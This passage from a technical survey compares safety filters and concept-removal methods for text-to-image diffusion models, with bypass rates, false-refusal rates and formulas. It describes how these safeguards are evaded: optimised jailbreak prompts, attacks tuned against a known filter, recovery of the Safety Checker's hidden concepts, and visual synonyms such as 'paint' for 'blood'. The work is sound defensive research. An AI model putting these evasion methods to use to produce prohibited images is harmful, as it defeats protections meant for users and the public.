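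A provider can also use a language model to classify prompts. Liu and colleagues tested one with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy was about 75% on explicit prompts, 76% on synonyms and 86% on optimised text. It took 0.38 seconds per prompt, much longer than the smaller filters that work on embeddings.

### Latent Guard: comparing embeddings with named concepts

Latent Guard uses a list of concepts, but it compares embeddings instead of words. The image model's text encoder embeds the prompt and every concept on the list. A small trained layer then gives more weight to the parts of the prompt that relate to a given concept. For the concept "murder", it gives "murdered" more weight than "a man". This produces one embedding for the concept and one for the prompt as it relates to that concept. The filter refuses the prompt if the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction for any concept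 on the list.

Training moves each concept's embedding closer to unsafe prompts about that concept and further from all other prompts, including the harmless counterparts. Liu and colleagues trained the layer on 578 concepts and kept 145 for testing. The table shows accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one.

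| Concepts | Prompts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Explicit | 86.8% | 0.985 |
| Seen in training | Synonym | 82.8% | 0.914 |
| Seen in training | Adversarial | 82.9% | 0.908 |
| Unseen | Explicit | 86.7% | 0.944 |
| Unseen | Synonym | 82.4% | 0.913 |
| Unseen | Adversarial | 81.9% | 0.915 |

The filter is about as accurate on concepts that were absent from its training data as on those it was trained on, but both kinds were on its list of concepts during the test. A provider can therefore add a concept without retraining the filter, but someone still has to put it on the list. When Liu and colleagues removed a random half of the list, accuracy on an outside collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

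The synonyms in this test also differ from visual synonyms, so Latent Guard's results on them are no evidence that it would catch visual synonym prompts. A prompt that uses "gun down" instead of "shoot" still describes violence, and its embedding can reflect that, whereas the embedding of a visual synonym prompt is, by definition, close to that of a harmless one.

Training Latent Guard without the harmless counterpart prompts cut its AUC for synonyms of seen concepts from 0.914 to 0.607. The filter was also weaker on prompts from other sources. Its accuracy was 70.1% on I2P prompts mixed with harmless captions, even with a threshold tuned to that collection. When Li and colleagues later set the threshold so that the filter refused 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 52% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts and 20% of I2P's on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

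### GuardT2I: turning the embedding back into words

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced GuardT2I, a filter that checks whether a prompt's wording matches its embedding. A language model turns the embedding into a sentence that expresses its content. They trained the model on 10 million web captions, including sexual ones, but no attack prompts.

The filter then searches the new sentence for 25 banned words, and a second model measures how similar the sentence is to the original prompt. In the published examples, harmless prompts have similarity scores of 0.90 to 1.00 and unsafe ones 0.01 to 0.37. The similarity check separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones better than the word list does. On four collections of unsafe prompts, it had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97 by itself, compared with 0.52 to 0.80 for the word list.

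This makes GuardT2I better suited to garbled prompts than to fluent ones. It would have to refuse 0.35% of harmless prompts to catch 95% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, and 35% to catch 95% of I2P's. The language model can reproduce a fluent prompt almost unchanged, and if the prompt contains no banned word, it passes both checks. GuardT2I can also wrongly refuse a harmless prompt that contains rare terms the language model cannot reproduce.

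### SafeGuider: one token, then a safer prompt

SafeGuider, by Qi and colleagues, uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. In the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. The end-of-sequence token comes after all the words, so its embedding can summarise the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues checked this on harmless captions and P4D prompts, and in every prompt the end-of-sequence token attended more to the other tokens than any other token did.

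In the first step, recognition, a small three-layer neural network calculates a safety score between 0 and 1 from the 768 numbers of this embedding. Qi and colleagues built a dataset of 19,860 embeddings for it: 9,275 from harmless web captions, 8,585 from a collection of mostly fluent unsafe prompts called META, and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. They used about 80% for training and the rest for testing. A prompt with a score above 0.5 goes to the image model unchanged.

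The second step edits the remaining prompts instead of refusing them:

1. The program removes each token in turn and recalculates the safety score, which shows how much that token contributes to the risk.
2. It ranks the tokens and tries removing combinations of them, keeping the six most promising versions at each stage, for up to 25 stages.
3. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.
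4. The image model draws a picture from that version.

SafeGuider's search slows image generation. In a test on sexual prompts and ordinary captions, an image took about 65 seconds without SafeGuider and 77 seconds with it.

The next table shows each filter's bypass rate. For SafeGuider, it covers only the recognition step.

| Prompt set | Status for SafeGuider | OpenAI | Azure | NSFW Text Classifier | GuardT2I | SafeGuider |
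|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META, sexual | In-domain | 96.9% | 83.0% | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.1% |
| META, other | In-domain | 99.2% | 78.6% | 37.0% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | In-domain | 30.3% | 15.5% | 3.4% | 17.7% | 1.1% |
| I2P, sexual | Out-of-domain | 91.0% | 82.0% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 5.5% |
| I2P, other | Out-of-domain | 97.4% | 85.2% | 47.7% | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| SneakyPrompt | Out-of-domain | 33.0% | 19.0% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
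| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | Out-of-domain | 25.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Ring-A-Bell, other | Out-of-domain | 82.8% | 2.7% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| P4D | Out-of-domain | 70.2% | 35.3% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 0.5% |

The values of 0.01% probably stand for zero. SafeGuider let through at most 5.5% of any set, and its out-of-domain results are about as good as its in-domain ones. However, its training data contained both fluent and optimised attacks, so the out-of-domain sets are new examples of broadly familiar types.

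Wang and colleagues argue that the final embedding mixes the signs of unsafe content with everything else in the prompt. Their filter, AEIOU, therefore uses the outputs of all the attention heads inside the text encoder. For each head, it calculates the direction that best separates unsafe from harmless training prompts, then averages a new prompt's scores along these directions. It caught at least 96% of the prompts in every unsafe collection. Most versions of AEIOU were trained on a sample of the same collections, so these are mainly in-domain results. A version trained without attack prompts still caught at least 98% of each attack collection.

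### Filters that use the picture

An image filter does not depend on the wording of the prompt, but it has to cover the right content. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 fixed concepts, each with its own similarity threshold. If the picture is close to any of three additional "special care" concepts, the checker applies stricter thresholds for the 17.

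The developers published the concepts' embeddings but not their names. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the names by matching the embeddings against those of long lists of candidate words. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts refer to children. None covers violence or gore, so the filter did not stop bloody pictures, even of children.

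Consistent with this gap, Qi and colleagues found that the Safety Checker let through 94% of Ring-A-Bell's non-sexual prompts but 7% of its sexual ones. It is also unlikely to catch a visual synonym for blood, because blood is not among the concepts it compares images with.

The filter can also miss nudity because it summarises the whole picture in one embedding. If a nude figure is a small part of a detailed scene, the rest of the scene can move the embedding away from the sexual concepts. One such prompt got past the filter about half the time. The filter also raises false alarms, blocking 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when Rando and colleagues replaced his name in the prompt with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

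Other filters check the partly generated image, as Li and colleagues' own classifier does. IGD classifies the noise that the denoiser predicts, and Wukong uses the denoiser's internal features. Li and colleagues compared IGD and Wukong with prompt filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with every threshold set to refuse 5% of harmless prompts. Across nudity and violence, IGD caught 91% of unsafe prompts on average and Wukong caught 84%. Among the prompt filters, GuardT2I and Latent Guard each caught 40%, and NSFW Text Classifier caught 25%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, IGD fell to 76% and Wukong to 78%, so their performance depends on the image model.

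*InGuard* combines several of these ideas. A classifier uses the embeddings from the image model's text encoder to sort prompts into unsafe, risky and benign. The system refuses unsafe prompts and adjusts the embeddings of risky ones, then checks an estimate of the final picture partway through generation. On five current models, it achieved a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% and disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer benign requests than a conventional pair of prompt and image filters. The test prompts came from the same production process as the training prompts.

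### Why optimised prompts can be easier to flag

OpenAI's service let through 91% of I2P's sexual prompts and 26% of Ring-A-Bell's. GuardT2I let through 25% and 0.8%, respectively. Both caught a larger share of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, even though only those prompts come from a search for ways past safety measures.

An optimised prompt has to produce a prohibited picture, so its embedding must contain enough information about the prohibited content for the denoiser to draw it. A filter that uses embeddings can detect the same information. Such prompts also differ from ordinary language, which is why they tend to fail GuardT2I's similarity check.

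Even a classifier that uses only the text may find something to flag, because many optimised prompts consist of fragments, some of which can be recognisable sexual words. The example from MMA-Diffusion that Qi and colleagues print contains at least two such words. But a fluent prompt can avoid them and resemble an ordinary request for a portrait.

Unreadable text does not always make a prompt easy to flag, because the topic and the filter's threshold also matter. OpenAI's service let through 70% of P4D's optimised prompts and 83% of Ring-A-Bell's non-sexual ones. In Li and colleagues' test, GuardT2I caught 85% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts but only 25% of its violence prompts.

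An attacker who knows the filter can also include it in the search, but the embedding must then contain enough prohibited content to affect the picture and little enough to pass the filter. When Yang and colleagues attacked GuardT2I this way, up to 71% of the prompts passed the filter, but at most 16% of all prompts both passed and produced a picture that Stable Diffusion's image filter flagged. Doubling the length of the search raised this to 24%. A similar attack on AEIOU succeeded for 28% of prompts, compared with 75% without the filter. After Wang and colleagues added 25 successful attack prompts to the training data, the rate fell to 6%. The highest success rate Qi and colleagues reported against SafeGuider was 1.84%. The teams used different prompts and judges, so these figures can't be used to rank the filters.

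### Bypassed prompts and unsafe pictures

Qi and colleagues list filters and modified models in the same table under "attack success rate", but measure them differently. For filters, the figure is the bypass rate. For modified models such as ESD, they generate three pictures per prompt and count the violations NudeNet detects. This difference makes filters look worse on I2P, because many of its prompts do not produce nudity even without a defence.

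Without defences, 60% of the I2P sexual prompts produced detected nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 65% did on FLUX.1. If OpenAI's service protected Stable Diffusion 2.1 and let through 91% of these prompts, between 51% and 60% of the full set would pass and produce detected nudity. Qi and colleagues report similar rates for two defences that act inside the model, 54% for SafeGen and 55% for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Their figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the comparison is only approximate.

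The difference could be larger on newer models. *InGuard* reports that I2P's sexual prompts produced pornographic pictures 3% to 16% of the time on five current models, compared with 45% to 60% for Ring-A-Bell's prompts. On these models, a filter that misses an I2P prompt is therefore much less likely to cause harm than one that misses a Ring-A-Bell prompt.

The bypass rate has the opposite problem for SafeGuider, because the complete system edits the prompts it flags instead of refusing them, and the edited versions can still produce nudity. Qi and colleagues measured this nudity separately, as the percentage by which SafeGuider reduced NudeNet's detections compared with the undefended model.

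| Prompt set | SafeGuider | ESD | Safety Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 83.3% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | 88.5% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 93.3% | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | 81.7% | 59.0% | 73.4% |
| P4D | 82.6% | 58.6% | 78.7% |

SafeGuider still ranks first, but its lead on I2P is only about two percentage points. In the table of attack success rates, it appears far ahead of ESD, at 5.5% compared with 32.4%. On Ring-A-Bell, its recogniser flagged nearly every sexual prompt, yet 18% of the detected nudity remained after editing. A provider mainly concerned with preventing nudity could refuse flagged prompts instead, but those users would get no picture.

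### Harmless prompts refused

A filter can catch every unsafe prompt by refusing everything, so its catch rate has to be read alongside its false refusals. Wang and colleagues measured both, using about 25,000 captions of everyday photographs from the COCO collection as harmless prompts. The last column shows how many unsafe prompts each filter catches when its threshold is set to refuse only 1% of harmless prompts.

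| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts refused | Caught at 1% false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.8% | 0.1% | 49.7% |
| Azure | 47.6% | 1.2% | 43.1% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 73.3% | 35.3% | 29.2% |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 16.9% |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 34.9% |
| AEIOU | 98.3% | 0.9% | 98.4% |

At the original thresholds, OpenAI's service caught less than half as many unsafe prompts as GuardT2I. With thresholds set so that both wrongly refused harmless prompts at the same rate, OpenAI's service caught more. Much of its apparent weakness therefore comes from a very high threshold for refusing prompts. NSFW Text Classifier has a low threshold and refuses about a third of harmless captions.

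Qi and colleagues found that GuardT2I refused 48% of harmless prompts from COCO, compared with the 7.8% that Wang and colleagues found. It also refused 73% of those from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web captions, while the commercial services refused at most 4% of either set. A stricter threshold could explain part of the gap between the two studies, but it would have brought little gain in safety, because the filter let through similar shares of attack prompts in both: 18% and 16% for MMA-Diffusion, and 11% and 14% for P4D.

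SafeGuider's recogniser wrongly flagged 0.70% of the prompts from Conceptual Captions and 0.15% of those from COCO. The Conceptual Captions figure may be too low, because the size of that test set, about 9,000 captions, suggests that it includes captions from the training data. Users whose prompts are wrongly flagged still receive a picture, because SafeGuider edits flagged prompts.

Captions are also an easy test of false refusals. Wang and colleagues removed every COCO caption that contained a sensitive word, and the remaining captions plainly describe photographs, whereas typical image prompts include artist names and lighting terms. A classifier could therefore partly learn to tell captions from user-written prompts rather than harmless prompts from unsafe ones. The I2P results suggest this. AEIOU flagged about 97% of the milder I2P prompts and SafeGuider 98.6% of the non-sexual ones,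 although Jin and colleagues' reviewers considered more than a third of I2P safe or irrelevant to image safety. Both filters probably refuse or edit many harmless prompts of this kind, which a test on captions cannot detect. *OVERT* (2025) is a harder test, with 4,600 harmless prompts that appear risky and 1,785 unsafe ones.

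## Removing a concept from the model, or steering away from it

Concept removal or steering can stop a model from generating a prohibited image even if an unsafe prompt gets past a filter. These methods usually break or weaken the link between a word, such as "nudity", and the images it produces, but other wording may still produce the same images.

Most of the basic methods date from 2022 to 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mainly tried to define concepts more broadly, limit damage to the rest of the model and support newer backbones.

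### Training the model away from a word

ESD comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). It needs no pictures, only a short text that names the concept. Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes:

1. The changing copy partly generates a picture from the concept's name.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once without a prompt.
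3. The program combines the two predictions into a target that points away from the concept.
4. It adjusts the changing copy to bring its prediction for the name closer to the target.

The target is the guidance formula with a minus sign:

target = ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here c is the embedded name and η is the strength of the removal, usually 1. In the earlier guidance example, the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, so the target is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If the prediction without a prompt has not changed, guidance at strength 7.5 now gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.16 − 0.20) = −0.10 when a user types the name, instead of 0.50. Guidance then pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to push towards it.

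Gandikota and colleagues derive this target from a broader aim:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the original model's probability that the picture x shows the concept. The higher this probability, the less likely the new model should be to draw x, whatever the prompt. However, the training corrects the model's predictions only for the name c, not for other words.

The choice of layers can partly make up for this. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, so it mainly affects prompts that contain the name. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help draw a concept even when the prompt does not mention it. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, ESD-x left other styles almost unchanged, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts produce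 nude pictures without mentioning nudity. On I2P, it reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

ESD-u, the version of ESD that changes these shared layers, still failed on most visual synonyms in the test by Huang and colleagues.

Removal can also be incomplete when the prompt does name the concept. After Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to remove "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, down from 74%. ESD had removed distinctive details such as crosses but often left the building.

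Receler builds on ESD but makes the change in a small added module, called an eraser. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), it also trains against adversarial prompts and uses a penalty to keep the eraser's effect local to the concept. The adversarial prompts extend the concept's definition beyond its original name, but only to wording found by the search for such prompts. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues point out in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) that users who have the model can remove a separate module, much as they can remove a filter.

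ESD's original form does not fit all current models. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (how the latent should move from noise towards a picture) instead of the noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with this model, but *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that applies ESD's target to velocities and penalises attention to the concept's tokens. It also describes DVE, which needs no training and treats a concept as a direction within the velocity. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead trains the model to maximise a reward for removing the concept.

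### Rewriting the weights in one calculation

UCE replaces training with a single calculation that takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values in cross-attention. The provider lists phrases to remove, a substitute for each and phrases to keep. For "nudity", the substitute is an empty prompt. UCE then finds the matrix W that minimises:

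Σ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers each removed phrase cᵢ and its substitute cᵢ*, and the second covers the phrases cⱼ to keep. The exact solution is:

W = (Σ W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) · A⁻¹, where A = Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ

Rearranging this gives the effect of the edit on any other embedding x:

W x − W_old x = Σ W_old (cᵢ* − cᵢ) · (cᵢᵀ A⁻¹ x)

The last bracket gives one number for each removed phrase, measuring how much x overlaps with that phrase after accounting for the other phrases on the lists. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the provider removes the phrase at (1, 0) and keeps the phrase at (0, 1). The overlap is then the first number of x, so a close synonym at (0.9, 0.44) receives 90% of the full change and a phrase at (0.2, 0.98) receives 20%.

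UCE should therefore work on wording close to the listed phrases but have much less effect on visual synonyms, whose embeddings are close to those of harmless prompts. The list of phrases to keep can widen this gap. For example, if it includes phrases about paint, the calculation protects words that a visual synonym for blood may use.

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports a similar problem with existing methods of this type, which define a concept by a few short prompts that name it. Paraphrases that avoid the name consistently get past the edit. The paper proposes defining the concept by the signals that the cross-attention layers produce instead of by text embeddings.

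Orthogonal Concept Erasure, by Sun and colleagues, mainly addresses the damage to other concepts. UCE adds a correction to the weights, which can change their size, their direction and the angles between neurons. In a small experiment, Sun and colleagues found that halving the weights hardly affected pictures of a cat, while slightly rotating the whole layer changed what the model drew. Rotating each neuron separately damaged the pictures in general. They concluded that an edit should change the direction of the weights but preserve their size and the angles between them, so they multiply the weights by a rotation P:

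minimise ‖P W C₁ − W C*‖² + ‖P W C₀ − W C₀‖², with PᵀP = I

C₁ contains the embeddings to remove, C* their substitutes and C₀ the embeddings to keep. The goal is the same as UCE's, but the condition on P allows only edits that preserve lengths and angles. Matching each concept to its own substitute can create conflicts when a provider removes many concepts at once. A second version therefore treats the removed concepts as one subspace and can remove 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

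This method still defines the concept with text embeddings, so it probably has the same gap as UCE for visual synonyms. A rotation is also reversible, so the edited layer keeps all its information about the concept. The edit works only if the later layers no longer turn that information into the unwanted picture.

Chatthee and colleagues also edit the key and value matrices, but they use training with limits on the change. One penalty applies until the output for the removed phrase is sufficiently different from the old one. Another applies if the output moves too far from a generic phrase, such as "person" for a celebrity:

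max(m − sim(W e, W_old g) / sim(W_old e, W_old g), 0)

Here e is the removed phrase, g is the generic one and sim is cosine similarity. With m set to 0.8, the removed phrase must keep at least 80% of its original similarity to the generic one. For nudity, Chatthee and colleagues removed "naked person" and also tested related phrases such as "nude woman". These phrases all name nudity explicitly, so they test how well the edit spreads to close synonyms, but not how well it spreads to harmless wording.

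### Steering while the picture forms

Steering of the kind that Safe Latent Diffusion uses adds a third noise prediction to the guidance formula. In its basic form, the calculation is:

guided noise = ε(z) + η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)] − β · [ε(z, s) − ε(z)]

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Safe Latent Diffusion applies its correction when generation is moving towards unwanted content. The user's prompt is c, the written list of unwanted content is s, and β sets the strength of the correction.

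This correction depends on the unfinished picture z as well as the list, so in principle it can work even when the prompt contains none of the listed words. It is still less effective when the list describes the picture poorly. For example, red liquid that the model is drawing as paint may not match a list that mentions blood and violence. The prompt can also push towards the unwanted picture more strongly than the correction pushes away from it.

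SAFREE acts earlier, on the prompt's embeddings. It represents unsafe concepts as a subspace, a set of directions in the embedding space, and finds the tokens in the prompt that appear to trigger them. It then projects those tokens away from the subspace. If the perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on span the subspace, the standard projection of an embedding e is:

e′ = e − Σ (uᵢ · e) uᵢ

The result has no component in any of the unsafe directions. However, the projection can remove only components that the embedding has. The word "blood" probably has a large component in a subspace for violence, but "paint" is likely to have a small one, so SAFREE would leave "paint" almost unchanged.

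Cai and colleagues argue that a single direction or signal is also too narrow for a broad concept. Violence can mean a gunfight or a riot as well as bloodshed, and in their examples SAFREE suppressed mainly the bloodshed. Their own method, prototype-guided erasure, defines a concept with generated pictures:

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept and a matching version of each without it.
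2. The model draws four pictures from every prompt, and CLIP embeds them.
3. The program subtracts the embeddings of the matching pictures without the concept from those with it.
4. It groups the differences into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which represents one form of the concept.
5. For each prototype, an optimisation finds a text embedding that matches it.

During generation, the prototype closest to the user's prompt replaces s in the steering formula. On I2P, Q16 flagged 5.2% of the pictures made with this method, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE and 35.6% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

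The method derives its prototypes from pictures but chooses between them using the prompt's text embedding. If no prototype is similar enough to the prompt, it applies no correction. A visual synonym could therefore avoid steering even if the picture it produces matches a prototype. Cai and colleagues' main tests for broad concepts used I2P and three collections of optimised prompts, so they don't establish whether this happens.

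### Suppressing neurons, heads and features

Some methods target the parts of the denoiser that generate the concept. According to *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024), ConceptPrune is based on the observation that certain neurons specialise in specific concepts. It removes those neurons without retraining the model.

CAD does something similar with attention heads, whose contributions add up to the layer's output:

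output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Every factor a normally equals 1. CAD scores each head by how much it contributes to the concept and suppresses the relevant ones, which is equivalent to lowering their factors.

SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the denoiser's internal signals as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable. SAeUron holds the features it links to the unsafe concept at a fixed level, then converts the result back into signals for the denoiser.

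These methods should depend less on wording than UCE or SAFREE, because different prompts for similar pictures may use the same neurons or heads. Huang and colleagues point out that designers still find these neurons and heads using prompts that name the concept, so they may miss ones that only a visual synonym activates. Suppressing more of the model reduces this risk but can damage harmless pictures that share visual features with the concept, such as pictures of ketchup when the concept is blood.

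In Huang and colleagues' nudity test with visual synonyms, NudeNet flagged 11% of the pictures generated with ConceptPrune and 12% with CAD, but 70% with SAeUron. Intervening deep inside the model can therefore block some of the other ways to produce such a picture, but not reliably.

### How far removing "nudity" spreads

*CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for focusing on the named target without considering related concepts. Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026), who developed AEGIS adversarial erasure, measured how far its effect spreads. They removed "nudity" with ESD and compared noise predictions for that word and for "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The comparison uses the start of generation, when the latent z is pure noise. They define three distances for a pair of words, a and b:

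- d₀ = ‖ε_old(z, a) − ε_old(z, b)‖² compares the two words in the original model. A small value means that the model treats them similarly.
- d₁ = ‖ε_new(z, a) − ε_old(z, b)‖² compares a word in the edited model with a word in the original. If a and b are the same word, a small value means that the edit hardly changed the prediction for it.
- d₂ = ‖ε_new(z, a) − ε_new(z, b*)‖² compares a word with an adversarial prompt b* in the edited model. Fengpeng Li and colleagues interpret a small value as a sign of vulnerability to attack.

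In the original model, "naked" was close to "nudity", while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. After ESD, d₁ grew for "nudity" and "naked" but changed little for the other three words. The removal had spread to "naked", which the model already treated like "nudity", but not to other words that people might use to ask for similar pictures. The distance d₂ remained small for all five words.

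The training goal helps explain this pattern. Let Δ be the squared distance between the original prediction for "nudity" and ESD's target. If training brings the new prediction to within a squared distance δ of the target, and δ is smaller than Δ, then the prediction must have moved by at least:

(√Δ − √δ)²

For example, if Δ is 100 and δ is 4, the squared distance between the old and new predictions is at least 64. This guarantee applies only to "nudity", the word used in training. Other predictions move only if they depend on the same weights in a similar way.

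The distances are limited evidence because they cover only five words and the first step of generation, when most of the picture is still undecided. A large d₁ shows that the prediction changed, but the model might still draw a nude figure. "Impure" is also a loose synonym for "nudity", so a removal method arguably should not change it much. Fengpeng Li and colleagues did not measure visual synonyms, but the results suggest that an edit would spread even less to prompts whose embeddings are further from the removed word.

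Tests with generated pictures support the main finding. Fengpeng Li and colleagues used prompts that all produced nudity on the original model. After ESD was applied to the model, 20% of the unaltered prompts still produced nudity. When the UnlearnDiffAtk attack optimised the prompts, the rate rose to 76% in one of their tables and 73% in others.

Their proposed solution replaces "nudity" in ESD's target with a learned embedding. The program repeatedly adjusts this embedding to bring the resulting prediction closer to both the original and the edited model's predictions for "nudity". The researchers believe this moves the embedding towards the centre of the wider concept. This change alone reduced the share of prompts that produced nudity from 20% to 6% before the attack and from 76% to 26% after it.

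The full method also trains on adversarial prompts, as AdvUnlearn does, and is designed to keep the weights close to their original values. When this conflicts with removing the concept, the method drops part of the update that would move the weights further away. The broader definition of the concept still starts from one word, and how far it extends depends on the result of the optimisation.

### Filtering the training data

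If a model never sees nudity or gore in training, there may be no need to remove it later. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of the training data. Training took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues' ESD paper. On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, about half of version 1.4's 796 but three times as many as version 1.4 with ESD.

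Version 2.1 used a less aggressive filter. Huang and colleagues tested it without any added defence and measured the share of pictures their judges flagged.

| Concept | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | I2P | 45% | 33% |
| Nudity | MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 31% |
| Nudity | Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 82% |
| Nudity | Visual synonyms | 98% | 54% |
| Violence | I2P | 13% | 12% |
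| Violence | Ring-A-Bell | 49% | 22% |
| Violence | Visual synonyms | 65% | 51% |

Version 2.1 has lower rates throughout, but they are still far from zero for most prompts. The filter is probably not the only reason for the drop, since it mainly targeted sexual images and the violence rates fell too. Fengpeng Li and colleagues note that version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, and that prompts optimised for one encoder may work less well on another. When they ran UnlearnDiffAtk on the undefended version 2.1, the attack succeeded for 97% of the nudity prompts.

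*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the training data from these other differences by training the same model many times and changing only the training set. The main set contained 7.94 million AI-generated images, of which the safety classifier LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% as unsafe. Other versions left out the flagged images or included extra copies of them. Each model then generated images from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts in nine unsafe categories. The researchers call the unsafe prompts adversarial, but they don't limit the term to prompts found by automated search, and many of the prompts come from sites where people share image prompts.

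| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing all the flagged images from the original training set reduced unsafe pictures by about a fifth. The training data made no measurable difference for safe prompts, which produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time with every training set.

The proportion of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 7.94 million, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A set of 1 million with the original proportion, about 12,000 unsafe images, gave 21.5%, not significantly different from the full set. Training for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images also made almost no difference. These results come from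 one family of models. The rate was also higher with only 100,000 images, so the pattern may not hold for small training sets.

Nudity and sexual content in generated images increased most consistently with the proportion of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. A model may need examples of nudity to draw it well, whereas hateful scenes often get their meaning from how ordinary elements are combined.

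The 16.6% rate that remained after filtering is the most important result for concept removal. To check whether LlavaGuard had missed unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model using only images that four separate classifiers considered safe, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. A model trained on filtered photographs and other real web images had a higher rate, 23.1%. More unsafe images may have remained in that set, because the four-way check covered only the AI-generated ones.

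Errors by the classifiers that judged the images also affect the measured rate. For the model trained without flagged images, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers. All four ranked the main training sets in the same order, so the effect of filtering is more certain than the exact rate that remains afterward.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. A model trained on pictures of red liquids, floors and people lying down may be able to draw a convincing scene of violence even if its training data contained none. This would also explain why removing a word is not enough, since the model uses the same parts in many other pictures.

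The text encoder also affects the result. Using SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to weaken unsafe meanings, lowered the unsafe rate on the filtered data from 16.6% to 9.6%. But further training can undo part of the benefit of filtering. Fine-tuning the original filtered model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that the model became better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones.

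## Visual synonyms: harmless words, prohibited pictures

Visual synonym prompts exploit a model's ability to build a prohibited picture from harmless parts. Researchers first used such prompts in 2024 to get past prompt filters. In 2026, work on AEGIS head steering used these prompts to study where in the model harmless words turn into a prohibited picture, and based a defence on the results.

### Where the idea comes from

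Prompt filters compare words or meanings, but things with different meanings can look alike. Yihao Huang, Le Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, turned this into an attack. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who developed AEGIS head steering.) If a picture shows a cup of red liquid, viewers cannot tell whether the prompt asked for blood or paint. A harmless phrase can therefore replace an unsafe word if:

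similarity to the eye ≈ 1, and similarity in meaning ≪ 1

"Gore" would not qualify as a replacement for "blood", because the two words are close in meaning and a filter that compares meanings can catch both.

The attack uses a language model to replace the unsafe words in a prompt, relying on what such models have learned about colours and shapes. Yihao Huang and colleagues did not have human viewers check whether the replacements describe things that look like the originals. Some of their published replacements are milder words for the same event rather than descriptions of something that looks like it.

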